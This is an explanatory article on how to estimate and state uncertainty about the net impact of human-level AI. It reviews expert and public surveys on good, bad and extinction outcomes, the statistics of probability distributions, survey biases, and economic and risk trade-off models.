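# The expected net impact of human-level AI, and how to state uncertainty about whether it is good or bad

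## What "net impact of human-level AI" means

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do essentially all the work humans can do. Its net impact is the benefits it brings minus the harms it causes. Nobody knows in advance what these will be, so estimating the net impact means averaging over many possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. This average is the expected net impact, which can be positive or negative.

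Many of the published estimates come from one survey question. AI researchers are asked to assume that human-level machines will exist at some point, and to judge how positive or negative their overall long-run impact on humanity will be. They divide 100% of probability among five answers. The best, "extremely good", could mean that human flourishing grows rapidly, and the worst, "extremely bad", could mean that humans go extinct. The three in between are "on balance good", "more or less neutral" and "on balance bad".

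Müller and Bostrom sent out an early version of the questionnaire in 2012 and 2013, and reported the replies of 170 experts in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers on the consequences of advanced AI in several rounds since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the 2024 round.

Respondents assume that the machines exist, so their answers are conditional probabilities. If someone gives 5% to "extremely bad" and thinks there is an 80% chance that such machines will ever appear, their overall probability of an extremely bad outcome from these machines is 4%.

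### Which machines

Müller and Bostrom avoided the phrase "human-level" because they expected it to provoke resistance. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was, and Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they might have done better to specify "most".

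AI Impacts kept the term HLMI but defined it more strictly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2025 paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, defines HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about what is feasible rather than what is in use. "Every task" includes physical work, such as wiring a house.

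The other relevant definition is of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute report on a standing panel of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses the term similarly, to mean AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including projects that last months.

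HLMI is harder to achieve in scope and price, because it includes physical work and requires machines to cost less than human workers. The AGI definition demands more skill, since the system has to outperform someone who is better than 90% of their colleagues. A world could therefore have AGI without HLMI. For example, software might outperform nearly every lawyer and accountant but cost three times as much, while no robot could reliably fix a leaking pipe. People in that world would still have paid work that machines could not do, which affects how good or bad the outcome is for them.

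Small changes in wording can greatly change some answers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the 2024 round, says researchers saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2042, but every occupation only by 2098. The two questions seem to describe nearly the same event, and the people who ran the survey do not know why the answers are 56 years apart. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of respondents told the news site Cybernews in October 2026 that AGI already exists. The definition there was looser, covering a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained human. That poll had only 103 respondents, but it shows that two people can mean very different things by "AGI".

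The definition may affect opinions about impact less than it affects opinions about dates. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed two groups of researchers in 2019. Those who had taken part in 2016 saw the "every task" definition again, while newly contacted researchers saw a milder one, in which machines do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The expected impact did not differ significantly between the two groups, but the test was weak because only 84 of the earlier participants replied to the survey.

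### Four choices that fix the quantity

Even if people agree on what human-level AI is, they can't estimate its "overall impact" without also choosing a baseline, a time horizon, whose welfare counts, and a unit. AI Impacts' question includes the words "humanity" and "in the long run", but leaves respondents to supply the rest. Two respondents could expect exactly the same future and still disagree about whether the impact is positive. The figures in the examples that follow are illustrations, not forecasts.

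The net impact of human-level AI depends on the baseline, which can be a world without it or one where it arrives later. Suppose an index of human welfare would reach 110 if human-level AI arrived in 2035, 100 if it never arrived, and 120 if it arrived in 2055 after two more decades of safety research. The net impact of AI arriving in 2035 is then +10 compared with never building it and −10 compared with waiting until 2055. The first comparison is the relevant one for deciding whether human-level AI should exist at all, and the second for deciding whether to delay it.

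Anyone estimating the net impact also has to assume something about the precautions people will take on the way to human-level AI. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a press release on a study from MIT and the University of Queensland, illustrates how much this assumption can matter. The study's 272 experts thought that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk were more than 10% likely to lead to catastrophe if current trends continued without further intervention. With reasonable and cost-effective precautions, they thought five of the 24 were that likely to.

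"In the long run" doesn't specify a period, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the next 20 years. If automation lowered welfare by 5 units a year for 20 years, while displaced workers looked for new work, and then raised it by 2 units a year for a century, the net impact would be −100 over the first 20 years but +100 over all 120. A longer horizon doesn't always favour AI, because the cumulative chance of a catastrophe can only stay level or rise as the period lengthens. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods relies on this point when it reasons that a respondent who gives extinction a 5% chance within 100 years presumably gives it at least 5% for all time.

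Net impact also depends on whose gains and losses count. The Forecasting Research Institute's 20-year question was about the United States, and AI Impacts' question is about humanity. If AI raised the annual income of one billion people in rich countries by $5,000 each and lowered that of the other seven billion by $1,000 each, the rich countries would gain $5 trillion a year, but the world as a whole would lose $2 trillion. "Humanity" is also ambiguous, since it may or may not include people not yet born, and a respondent who includes them would count extinction as a much larger loss.

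The unit is the hardest of the four to settle, because benefits and harms come in different kinds, such as income, years of life and political freedom. The experts in the MIT and Queensland study used a definition of catastrophe that covered more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harms. Treating those two thresholds as equivalent would value each death at $100,000, though the researchers did not offer them as an exchange rate. If an AI added $2 trillion to world output and caused one million deaths, the harm at that value would be $100 billion and the net impact +$1.9 trillion. At $10 million per death, the harm would be $10 trillion and the net impact −$8 trillion.

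### The statistical terms, on one small example

Take an imaginary researcher who answers the survey question as follows. The codes in the middle column are those of Zhang and colleagues.

| Answer | Code | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | +2 | 20% |
| On balance good | +1 | 35% |
| More or less neutral | 0 | 20% |
| On balance bad | −1 | 15% |
| Extremely bad | −2 | 10% |

The right-hand column is a probability distribution, which gives every possible outcome a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. The outcomes at either end are its tails. In the lower tail, this researcher has put 10% on something like extinction. Adding the 15% for "on balance bad" gives a 25% probability of net harm.

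The median is the middle of the distribution. Counting up from the worst answer, the running total goes 10%, 25%, 45%, 80%, so it passes the halfway mark at "on balance good", and that is the median. Finding it takes only the order of the answers. The mean, or expected value, takes numbers as well. Multiply each code by its probability and add the results:

(2 × 0.20) + (1 × 0.35) + (0 × 0.20) + (−1 × 0.15) + (−2 × 0.10) = 0.40

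The mean of 0.40 is well below the median of +1 because the bad outcomes lower the mean without moving the median. Either number can serve as the central estimate, the single figure used to summarize the distribution.

The standard deviation measures how widely the outcomes spread around the mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For this researcher, the average squared distance is 1.54 and the standard deviation is about 1.24, three times the mean.

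An interval is a range with a probability attached. The range from −1 to +2 contains 90% of this distribution, so "between −1 and +2, with 90% probability" is a correct statement of the researcher's view, but it leaves out extinction. The usual convention is to cut 5% from each end, which here gives −2 to +2, the entire scale.

Survey reports also contain another kind of interval, which shows how precisely the survey estimates a group's average answer. This interval narrows as more people reply, even if they disagree widely. Grace and colleagues caution readers about this in their chart of HLMI arrival dates. The 2023 band is thinner than the 2022 band because the sample was larger, and individual forecasts had not converged.

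Calibration describes a forecaster's record over many questions. Someone who gives 90% intervals for a hundred quantities is calibrated if about ninety of the intervals contain the true value, and overconfident if only sixty do. The long-run impact of human-level AI is a single case, so nobody can establish a forecaster's calibration from it alone.

The choice between mean and median also arises when summarising a group's answers, and it can matter a lot. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing. The median answer was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because a few respondents gave very late dates, which could be as late as 5000.

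The median probabilities for the five answers need not add up to 100%, because each is the middle reply to one answer taken separately. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2017) reports medians of 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5% for the 2016 respondents, which add up to 80%. Together, these figures may not match any one respondent's views. Mean probabilities add up to 100%, apart from rounding, if every respondent's probabilities do.

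### What the codes assume

Zhang and colleagues avoided the difficulty by calculating each respondent's expected value before summarising the group. The median respondent in 2019 scored 0.59, roughly halfway between "more or less neutral" and "on balance good". Interpreting that score requires accepting the codes, which involve two substantial assumptions.

One assumption is that the steps are equal. Moving from "more or less neutral" to "on balance good" adds one point, as does moving from there to "extremely good". But the labels only rank the answers, without specifying how far apart they are. A respondent who associates the middle of the scale with modest gains and the top with a transformed world would want the last step to be much bigger.

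The codes also treat an extreme harm as exactly cancelling an extreme benefit. A researcher who is certain that the impact will be neutral scores 0, as does one who gives rapid flourishing and extinction a 50% chance each. This is hard to defend as a general rule, since extinction is permanent and a period of rapid growth in flourishing need not be. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than flourishing is good would code extinction below −2, which would lower the average for every respondent who gave it any probability. The survey data can't determine what that code should be, because respondents gave probabilities and did not rate how good or bad each outcome was.

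It is also unclear what respondents meant by "extremely bad". Grace and colleagues asked separately about the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the answers were close to those for "extremely bad". They take this as a sign that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined were of that kind. The survey has no comparable check for "extremely good", which could mean anything from a long economic boom to the end of most disease.

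These objections matter less for Zhang and colleagues' comparison of 2019 with 2016, since the same scale applied in both years. They matter much more when someone takes the distance from zero as a measure of how good human-level AI would be. The median answer has the advantage of staying the same under any codes that keep the five answers in order, but it is also unaffected by how bad the worst outcome is.

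## What experts and the public expect overall

Most AI researchers who answer the five-part question think human-level machines are more likely to be good for humanity than bad. Most of them also give at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In two recent surveys about AI's effect on the United States, the public was less hopeful than the experts.

### Surveys from 2012 to 2022

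Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people to take their survey, and 170 (31%) replied. The respondents came from four groups. The PT-AI group had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and the AGI group had attended meetings on artificial general intelligence. The EETN group belonged to the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the TOP100 group consisted of highly cited authors in the field. Response rates ranged from 10% in the EETN group to 65% in the AGI group. The table shows the average probability each group gave to each answer, with the number of replies in brackets.

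| Group | Extremely good | On balance good | More or less neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI (43) | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI (72) | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| EETN (26) | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| TOP100 (29) | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| All (170) | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

The people who had gone to meetings about AGI put 52% on the two extreme answers, compared with 28% for the most cited authors. They gave a higher probability to an extremely good outcome and three times the probability to an extremely bad one. They supplied 72 of the 170 replies, so they strongly influence the overall figure of 18% for "extremely bad". If each group counted equally, that figure would be 14%.

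Later surveys avoided this problem by inviting everyone who had recently published at leading machine-learning conferences, whatever they thought about the future of AI. In 2016, 352 researchers replied, about 21% of those invited. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues received 524 replies to 2,652 invitations, a response rate of 20%. In 2022, AI Impacts received 738 replies, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%. The next table compares the medians for 2016 and 2019 with the results of the 2023 survey.

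| Answer | 2016 median | 2019 median | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 20% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 25% | 27% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 16% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 2% | 5% | 9% |

The median for "extremely good" fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in all three years. Zhang and colleagues' figure was 2%, but AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* notes that their question was similar rather than identical.

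AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* compares all respondents' answers from 2016 and 2022. The median probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in both years, but the share of respondents who gave it a probability of 50% or more rose noticeably from 3% in 2016.

### The 2023 survey

Grace and colleagues ran their largest survey in October 2023. They invited authors from six conferences and journals, up from two in 2022, and 2,778 of them replied (about 15%). Of these, 2,704 answered the five-part question. The medians and means in the table come from *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

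On average, respondents gave a 52% probability to the two good answers and 27% to the two bad ones. Using Zhang and colleagues' numerical codes for the answers, the average distribution has an expected value of 0.39, a bit less than halfway from "more or less neutral" to "on balance good". The mean for "extremely good" is more than double the median because some respondents were very optimistic.

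The individual answers are more informative than these averages. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents were "net optimists", meaning they thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, while 59% of net pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely good" ones. Across the whole sample, 64% gave some probability to both extremes.

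About a third of all respondents (68% × 48%) were net optimists who gave "extremely bad" at least a 5% chance. They made up more than half of the 58% of respondents who gave it at least that chance. Many researchers therefore think AI will probably turn out well but has a substantial chance of ending in catastrophe.

A net optimist's forecast can have a negative expected value, because the label depends only on which outcomes are more likely, not how good or bad they are. Someone who gives 55% to "on balance good", 10% to "more or less neutral" and 35% to "extremely bad" is a net optimist, but their forecast has an expected value of −0.15 using Zhang and colleagues' codes. The 68% is therefore not the share of researchers who expect a positive net impact.

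Respondents were less worried about the worst outcome in 2023 than in 2022. The mean probability they gave to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Worry fell even though the date by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance moved 13 years closer. The larger set of conferences in 2023 probably doesn't explain the drop, because respondents from the four new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two.

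### Extinction and permanent disempowerment

In 2023, each respondent also received one of three questions about extinction. The first was about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The second covered only cases where this happens because humans can't control advanced AI systems. The third was the same as the first, but limited to 100 years.

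| Version | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI-related cause | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control only | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Any AI-related cause, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Loss of control is only one way AI might cause extinction, so the probability given for it should be no higher than the probability of extinction from AI overall. It was higher, both in the median and in the share of respondents giving at least 10%. Different people answered each version, and the gap between 47% and 51% is small enough that it could be due to chance. Naming a specific cause may also have made the disaster easier to imagine and so seem more likely.

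These answers differ more from the answers to the five-part question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the first extinction question, gives the researchers' mean answer to it as 16.2%. The mean for "extremely bad" in the five-part question was 9%. If anything, the second figure should be higher, because "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and the five-part question assumes that HLMI will exist. The format probably explains the difference. Respondents who have to divide 100% among five outcomes must also think about the good ones, and any probability they give to extinction leaves less for the other outcomes. The median was 5% in both cases, so the format seems to matter most for people who give high answers.

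AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the first extinction question was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, the mean of 1,489 answers was 18.2%. Of these respondents, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, gives the same mean and median in round numbers.

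The doubling of the median overstates how much opinion changed. People usually answer such questions in round numbers, and 5% and 10% are obvious choices. In 2023, 47% of respondents gave at least 10% on the first version, so the median would rise from 5% to 10% if only a few more people did. The mean rose by about two percentage points.

These figures also cover permanent disempowerment, so they are not estimates of the chance that everyone dies. Estimates for extinction alone can be much lower. In 2022, Karger and colleagues asked several groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report that the median answer was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, who have strong records of accurate forecasting.

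### Asking only whether the impact is positive or negative

Many surveys use a simpler question that asks respondents to choose one answer on a scale from positive to negative. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked experts and the public about AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years, and published the results in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the same country and period in April and May 2026. The small Cybernews poll of October 2026 asked researchers about the long-run effect on humanity. All three asked about AI in general and did not tell respondents to assume it would reach human level.

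| Survey | Group | Expect a positive impact |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2025 | AI experts | 56% |
| Pew, 2025 | US adults | 17% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI experts | 57.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Superforecasters | 69.8% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Public | 42.0% |
| Cybernews, 2026 | AI researchers | 48.5% |

The two surveys' results on the United States are almost the same for experts but 25 percentage points apart for the public. The public may have become more hopeful between the surveys. The difference could also come from the samples, since the institute's public participants had agreed to make forecasts about AI and may be more interested in it than most people.

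A single choice on this scale leaves out most of what the five-part question records. Suppose one person is certain that AI will be "on balance good", while another gives 60% to "extremely good" and 40% to "extremely bad". Both could reasonably choose "positive", so their survey answers would be identical even though the second person sees a 40% chance of something like extinction and the first sees none.

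Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by the Generation Lab in which 72% of 216 computer science professors said they were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end". In the AI Impacts survey of the same year, a similar share of respondents (68%) were net optimists, and about half of these also saw a serious chance of catastrophe. The Generation Lab result doesn't show how many of the optimistic professors did.

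Answers about AI's overall impact in the Cybernews poll don't show how many researchers considered a major risk plausible. Playtech reports that 29.1% of the researchers expected a negative impact (19.4% somewhat negative and 9.7% extremely negative). But 63.7% thought it somewhat or very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. At least a third of the researchers must therefore have found this plausible without expecting AI to be harmful overall.

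A "positive" answer can also combine different kinds of gains and losses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 72.7% of experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, and 68.4% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. If the same experts answered each question, at least a quarter expected both a positive impact overall and worse relationships. Their answers don't show how they weighed the gains against the losses.

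The size of the impact is also missing. The institute measured it separately by asking how AI in 2040 would compare with past technologies on a ten-level scale. Level 8 means as important as electricity, level 9 means as important as agriculture, and level 10 means comparable to the rise of humans. Experts gave a 35% chance to level 8 and another 35% to levels 9 and 10 combined. Among those who had also answered in 2025, the mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The scale measures only size, so a technology could reach level 10 by being either extremely good or extremely bad.

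Verbal answers about probability are hard to compare with numbers. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. "Somewhat likely" could mean 10% to one person and 60% to another, so the result shows that many Americans take the possibility seriously, but not that they consider it more probable than researchers do. In the same survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots said they found them at least somewhat helpful.

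The simpler question takes seconds to answer and requires no experience with probabilities, so it is practical for large samples of the public. It can show whether one group is more hopeful than another, but estimating the expected net impact requires the distribution.

### Non-response

Response rates for the researcher surveys have fallen from about 21% in 2016 to 10% in 2024. The people who replied may have stronger views about AI's future than those who didn't reply. AI Impacts says it tested for this. In 2023, Grace and colleagues compared response rates across groups of researchers and found that most were similar.

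That test helps if opinions vary mainly between the groups being compared. It can't detect whether people who worry about the subject were more likely to reply than otherwise similar people who don't. If only 20% of the people who ignored the 2024 survey would have given extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, the share among everyone invited would be about 23%, instead of the 51% found among respondents. The sampling error on that 51% is only about 2.5 percentage points in either direction, and a larger sample wouldn't correct for non-response.

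About 760 of the people who answered the extinction questions in 2024 gave a probability of at least 10%. Grace and colleagues claimed after the 2023 survey that serious concern about AI was not limited to a small number of experts. Non-response can't undermine that claim, though it does weaken any claim about what the typical researcher thinks.

It isn't clear which way these surveys are biased. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that they may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Portfolio notes that the 2024 sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts collects names.

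### Whether the questions create the concern

Critics also object that AI Impacts has a longstanding interest in existential risk and asks about extinction directly, which may lead respondents to give weight to a possibility they would not have raised themselves. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* begins with the January 2024 headlines about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Such headlines omit that the question also covered disempowerment, and they can make a median opinion sound like a measured risk.

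Surveys give a different picture when researchers describe their concerns in their own words. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes one such survey. The team sorted thousands of answers by hand and concluded that the concerns were more varied, immediate and social than talk of extinction suggests. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 researchers, apparently the same one, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

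As Portfolio also points out, this doesn't contradict AI Impacts' results. A person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about a problem that seems certain or is already happening. For example, 83% of AI Impacts' own respondents in 2024 thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half said the same about powerful AI systems with the wrong goals.

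AI Impacts also responds in its FAQ to the complaint that only some respondents received each extinction question. It says that everyone who completed the survey was asked about such outcomes twice, once in the five-part question and once in one of the three extinction questions. This defence works well for the median, since the four medians in 2023 were 5%, 5%, 5% and 10%. It works less well for the mean, which was 9% on the five-part question and 16.2% on the first extinction question.

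The respondents also don't seem to have been selected for being alarmed about AI. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 of them to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% said to a large extent or almost entirely.

### Whether AI researchers can forecast this

Another objection is that the respondents know how to build AI systems but have no special knowledge of how those systems will affect society. Grace and colleagues largely accept this, describing the respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting" who may also lack knowledge of the non-technical factors. They defend the answers as one piece of evidence, since researchers are familiar with the technology and how it has progressed.

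People with better forecasting records tend to be more optimistic. In Karger and colleagues' study, superforecasters gave a much lower probability of extinction than AI experts did, and in the 2026 panel, more of them expected a positive impact. But superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that were resolved within months or a few years, and their accuracy may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away.

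Researchers may also have a personal interest in believing that AI is beneficial. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI with 212 members of the public. Among these practitioners, 31% thought companies should be able to train models on public data without the copyright holders' consent, compared with 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin suggest a possible conflict of interest, since many practitioners have well-paid jobs and could benefit from faster development. The same incentive could make practitioners more hopeful about AI's overall impact, but so could their experience with the technology.

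### Self-selected samples

Groups that gathered out of interest in AI risk give much higher estimates. The table compares answers to questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment.

| Group | Year | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers, first question | 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI Impacts' researchers, first question | 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |
| Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security (before 2100) | 2026 | 25% | 34% |
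| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | before 2026 paper | 40–60% | 50.5% |

The summit figures come from 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* complained that the summit was an echo chamber, saying that the organisers choose guests partly because they share certain ideas, ask them to read memos by prominent people in the same circle, and then present the poll as agreement among leaders. The survey is a fair record of what those guests believe, but not an independent check on whether they are right.

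Self-selection probably explains much of the Harvard result as well. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists other possible reasons: the organisers added the word "unimpeded" to the question, they had the audience choose from ranges instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced a good deal in the two years since the researchers answered.

Loakman and Lin criticise Pew for surveying only people in the United States and for taking its public sample from a standing panel, which they say creates a substantial response bias. Their own sample is more international but has similar problems, because they recruited through university email lists, social media, Reddit and a survey-exchange website, and encouraged participants to share the survey. Pew's samples were also much larger, with more than 5,000 members of the public and more than 1,000 experts.

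## Estimating benefits and dangers separately and subtracting them

Survey questions about AI's overall impact leave respondents to add up the effects in their heads. The alternative, decomposition, is to list the effects, estimate each one and combine the estimates. Critics can then object to a single estimate instead of the whole judgement, and specialists can estimate the effects they know most about.

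### From a list of effects to a net figure

An estimate of net impact will come out too low if it includes every known danger but only the obvious benefits. *Scaling Up Humanity*, an older research summary, noted that AI's risks had received a lot of attention, but that there had been little systematic discussion of how AI might be beneficial in the long term.

Effects can also overlap. Suppose AI develops a drug that earns its maker $10 billion, and patients value the extra health at $50 billion. Adding the two would count the $10 billion twice, because the patients' $50 billion already includes what they paid for the drug.

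Each estimate should state the scenario it assumes, including how capable the AI is, when it arrives and what precautions people take. Subtracting the harms of a world without safety rules from the benefits of a carefully regulated one gives a figure that applies to neither world. Both estimates also need the same baseline, period and unit, and using the same unit requires an exchange rate between money and lives.

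The last step is to subtract the mean harm from the mean benefit, which always gives the mean net impact. This doesn't work for medians. If the benefit is certain to be 50, and the harm has a 90% chance of being 0 and a 10% chance of being 1,000, subtracting the medians gives +50, but the mean harm is 100, so the expected net impact is −50.

### The economic benefits

The most detailed forecasts of the benefits cover the American economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The paper is a joint project of the Forecasting Research Institute and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago.

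The median respondent in each group expected the economy to grow by about 2.5% a year. Government and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. The economists expected only a modest boost because electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and because an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips could slow growth.

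Respondents also made forecasts for a "rapid" scenario, which is closer to human-level AI. In this scenario, AI systems surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, at no greater cost. Economists gave it a 14% chance on average. The table shows their median forecasts.

| Measure | Recent figure | 2050, overall forecast | 2050, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
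| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 55.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |
| Average life satisfaction, out of 10 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.5 |

Karger and colleagues calculate that the extra growth under rapid progress would bring the economy's output in 2050 to $54.7 trillion, compared with $43.7 trillion in the overall forecast. In the rapid scenario, AI experts expected growth of 5.3% a year in the late 2040s, which was faster than economists expected. No group's median was close to the 30% that some researchers have discussed, though respondents may have relied too heavily on the historical data displayed in the survey.

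Rapid AI progress looks good for output and household income but slightly bad for life satisfaction, although superforecasters expected life satisfaction of 7.0 in 2050 whether progress was rapid or slow. A growth forecast is therefore not enough to estimate the total benefit.

The job figures show how to use a baseline. Under rapid progress, labour force participation falls by 7 percentage points, from 62% in early 2026 to 55% in 2050. Under slow progress, when AI should have little effect, it still falls by 2.8 points. Karger and colleagues attribute the remaining 4.2 points to AI. That is about 11 million people, which they round down to 10 million.

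Some respondents had already allowed for harms in their growth forecasts, because they thought that large numbers of people leaving work, social unrest or existential risk could slow the economy in the rapid scenario. If a forecaster lowers a benefit from 120 to 100 because of unrest, subtracting another 20 for the same unrest would count it twice.

The forecasts are also very uncertain. For the late 2040s under rapid progress, the median economist gave a 10% chance of growth below 1.0% and a 10% chance of growth above 7.0%. Karger and colleagues broke down the variance of economists' growth forecasts for 2030 by source. About 79% came from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario, and 16% from disagreement among economists about that growth. Uncertainty about which scenario would happen added 5%, and disagreement about that added 0.3%. Knowing how capable AI will be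 would therefore barely narrow these forecasts unless economists also learned more about its effects.

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only about 3% completed the survey. Non-response could therefore bias the results, although the team adjusted the economists' answers for experience and region.

### Lower risk from other catastrophes

AI might also reduce the chance of other catastrophes. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments of speakers in the AI risk debate, describes the argument that humanity faces threats from nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change, and that advanced AI could help solve problems people currently can't. An opinion column in the Bangkok Post argues that AI is more likely to lower overall existential risk than raise it, because limiting existing risks requires better science.

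*Differential technological development*, an early analysis by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tested this argument with a simple model. It used a survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, in which the median participant gave a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100. Advanced AI accounted for 5 percentage points of this, leaving 14 for everything else. The model spread those 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, or about 0.16 points a year, and assumed that safe AI would eliminate whatever remained of them as soon as it arrived.

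If AI arrives a year earlier, the world avoids 0.16 percentage points of other risk but has one less year to prepare. Suppose 20 years of safety research would halve the risk from AI, from 5% to 2.5%. Each lost year of research then adds 0.125 points of risk, so earlier AI is slightly safer overall. If 10 years of research would halve the risk, each lost year adds 0.25 points, and earlier AI is more dangerous. The two effects balance if halving the risk takes about 15 years.

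The same assumptions allow a comparison with never building advanced AI. If safe AI arrived in 2050, it would remove about 8 points of other risk by 2100, which is more than the 5 points that AI adds. If it arrived in 2075, it would remove only about 4 points.

Open Philanthropy had little confidence in the conference's estimates and expected its participants to be unusually worried about catastrophes. Spreading the other risks evenly over time is also unrealistic. If a dangerous new technology is due in 2060, getting safe AI in 2045 instead of 2050 doesn't change that danger. Safe AI would not necessarily eliminate every other threat either, since countries could still use nuclear weapons.

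The result also depends on which other risks the estimate includes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that a one-year delay in superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than humans) would reduce AI risk by about 1% and increase risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, by only 0.0001%. Delay still reduces total risk after adding climate change, natural pandemics and nuclear war, which the paper gives about a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe. The argument for earlier AI is stronger if future technologies, such as synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology, pose large risks, but there is little historical evidence for estimating those risks.

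AI could make other dangers worse too. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests ways less advanced systems could affect existing sources of risk, but doesn't assess the net effect. A complete estimate would have to include both the dangers AI worsens and the ones it reduces, and count each event once. If AI helps someone cause a pandemic, that could count as a harm from AI or as an increase in pandemic risk, but not both.

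### The dangers

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the MIT and University of Queensland study of 272 experts. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It had three rounds, from September to November 2025.

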